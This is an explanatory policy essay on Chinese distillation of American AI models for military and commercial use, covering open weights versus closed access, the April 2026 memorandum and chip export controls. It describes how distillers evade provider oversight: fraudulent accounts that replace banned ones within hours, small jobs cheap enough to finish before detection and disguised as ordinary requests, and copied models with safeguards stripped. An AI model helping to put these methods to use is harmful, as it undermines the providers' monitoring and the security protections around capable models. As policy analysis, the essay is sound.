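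In another case, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. According to Cheung, they had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that training their model on these answers greatly improved it.

These examples only weakly support Cheung's broader argument that Chinese researchers want frontier reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that is most expensive to develop. GPT-3.5 was older and weaker than GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation, and summarising code or labelling posts requires little extended reasoning. Publication delays at Chinese journals may explain some of this, and newer work may be more ambitious.

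Not all of the 80 or so documents involved American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it could run on a drone, and AMS researchers did something similar with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not say whether either team used an American model as the teacher. Cheung finds that most distillation for public security seems to start from Chinese models.

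Some of the Chinese papers deal with how to keep such copying from being detected.

Chinese companies have used distillation on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The PLA issued a notice in May 2026 requesting models from all three companies, including Moonshot's Kimi, according to the House committees' November 2026 report. The PLA may therefore benefit from closed American models without contacting an American company.

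Cheung also cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 generated text naming OpenAI as its creator, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max generated text identifying itself as Claude. This is weaker evidence of distillation than Anthropic's account records, because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and a model trained on it can reproduce another model's name even if nobody deliberately distilled that other model.

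### Open weights compared with closed access

A military user can download an open model, use a closed model through an interface, or train a local model on a closed model's answers.

| | Open weights | Closed model through an interface | Local model trained on a closed model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the American company cut off access? | No | Yes, but users may return with new accounts | Only before the user has collected enough answers |
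| Can it observe the use? | No | Yes | It can see the questions, but not what the local model does |
| Does the model run on an isolated military network? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much capability passes? | Everything the published model can do | Everything the company offers, while access lasts | Selected skills |
| What does the user pay for? | Computers and staff | Each use | The answers, a base model, training, computers and staff |

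A small project would be difficult to cut off because it needs so few answers. Summarizing 100,000 pieces of code, at 500 tokens per piece and 100 per summary, would take 60 million tokens. At one or two dollars per million tokens, roughly what OpenAI charged for GPT-3.5, that would cost about $60 to $120. OpenAI would have to notice the account before the job was finished, and the requests might look like an ordinary programmer's.

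Larger campaigns are easier to spot but still hard to stop. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Anthropic could still name three companies and describe what each wanted. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and evaluation, Moonshot on reasoning and tool use by agents, and MiniMax on coding and tool use. Meta had no comparable records of who was using Llama or for what.

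Privacy is one of the real advantages of open weights for an army. If a PLA laboratory sent thousands of questions about a particular radar to an American company's model, the company, and perhaps the US government, could learn what the laboratory was working on. With Llama on its own computers, the laboratory could ask the same questions in private. It could also fine-tune the model on secret documents and keep using it in a war, when a foreign company would almost certainly cut off service.

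Open weights are also better for distillation itself. Before a language model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Anyone with the weights can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them by reducing

$$L = \sum_w p_T(w)\,\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

where $p_T(w)$ and $p_S(w)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $w$. $L$ is zero when they agree completely.

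Suppose the teacher model is completing a sentence about a missile's range and gives "kilometres" a probability of 70 per cent, "km" 25 per cent and "miles" 5 per cent. A developer who sees only the text might get "kilometres", and would need many more answers to estimate the probabilities of the other words. The makers of closed models usually show the text and at most a few of the probabilities, so the student model gets less information from each answer.

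Distillation from a closed model also requires a student model to train, so closed access can't fully replace open weights. Vicuna, the chatbot that ChatBIT was tested against, is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. In spring 2023, a Chinese team without Llama would have had to use either a much weaker small model or GLM-130B as its student. By the time Unit 96941 published its paper in 2025, it could choose from many domestic models. It could also have replaced GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek's V3 as the teacher and run the whole project offline.

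A distilled model may be good at the task it was trained for and poor at others. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system" and does not make a country independent of frontier AI. Those capabilities may be enough for a military unit that only needs code summaries. Planning against an enemy who does something unexpected requires much broader ability, and a model trained on a fixed set of answers is more likely to fail at it.

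Whether a complete copy of an open model is better than a partial copy of a closed one depends on the models. Users of LLaMA-13B had the complete model, but it was weak compared with GPT-4, and a model trained on GPT-4's answers could have beaten it at some tasks. Open models have advantages over closed access in secrecy and permanence regardless of their quality, but Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen offer the same advantages.

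### The April 2026 memorandum and China's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum on distillation. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that in it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models.

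Kratsios accepted that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times quoted him. According to ASIS International, a security industry association, he worried that they could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could deliberately remove security protocols. The low cost mainly threatens American companies' sales. An army gains less from good benchmark scores if the model performs poorly on unfamiliar problems, though it may well want a model with fewer safeguards.

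The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. The think tank paper *AI Distillation Attacks* (IAPS, 2026) found this insufficient and asked for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and chip access. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026).

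China rejected the charge. It accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies had engaged in similar practices, Reuters reported. The Trump administration later alleged that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied this and attributed the model to its own innovations.

The Chinese government has a point about American practices. Distillation is common throughout the industry, and Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that American laboratories trained their models on material scraped from the internet. But the American complaint is about unauthorised access, and China's general denial does not address the published papers in which Chinese researchers name the American models they used.

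Cheung reports that Han, the Xiangtan University scholar, proposed making the practice legal in China through a compulsory licence, which would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee even if the foreign companies objected. The PLA has also begun to worry about its own models. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University warned that outsiders could reconstruct a model's capabilities without its weights, and proposed ways to make the model's public outputs less revealing.

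It is hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit of a distillation campaign, which depends partly on how well the laboratory uses the data. Cheung calls distillation's role in China's AI industry problematic but "not decisive".

### The case for controlling chips instead

The more promising target for restrictions may be the chips that Chinese companies need to train new models. McFaul and Bresnick, the CSET researchers who studied PLA purchasing notices, argue that China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, many of which trained them on American-designed chips, and that the PLA then uses the models for military purposes. Restricting the chips should therefore slow both the laboratories and the PLA.

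The PLA also wants American chips for its own use. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, one buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations. A year earlier, a PLA unit had sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, so it did not need to own the hardware.

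McFaul and Bresnick do not compare controls on chips with controls on weights, but chips are easier to control because a smuggler has to move each one physically, whereas anyone can copy a weights file in an instant. BIS argued in 2025 that an adversary without the weights of an advanced model would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, and the notices show that some PLA units want Nvidia's chips anyway, but not that they need them. McFaul and Bresnick could not measure how many the PLA uses, and many of the documents they reviewed required domestic technology.

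Evasion is the harder problem. Chinese firms have responded to each new restriction by stockpiling, smuggling, using front companies or renting computing power abroad, according to Just Security. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

American policy has not been consistent either. In January 2026 the government replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to commercial buyers in China (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)).

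The November 2026 rule targets rented computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule may face a legal challenge, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its regulations, as WilmerHale points out.

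Even if the rule works perfectly, it will not prevent anyone from training a model like LLaMA-13B. An A100 counts for 4,992 units, so a Chinese company could rent the equivalent of 2,400 A100s without reaching the threshold. Meta developed the first LLaMA family on 2,048 A100s. With that many, the final training run for LLaMA-13B would take about 66 hours, and the finished model can run on one old chip.

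Chip controls can therefore do little about a project like ChatBIT, but they could slow the development of much larger models. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Just Security. China would gain roughly that much time if an American company published its best model, and less from the weaker models that Meta now publishes.
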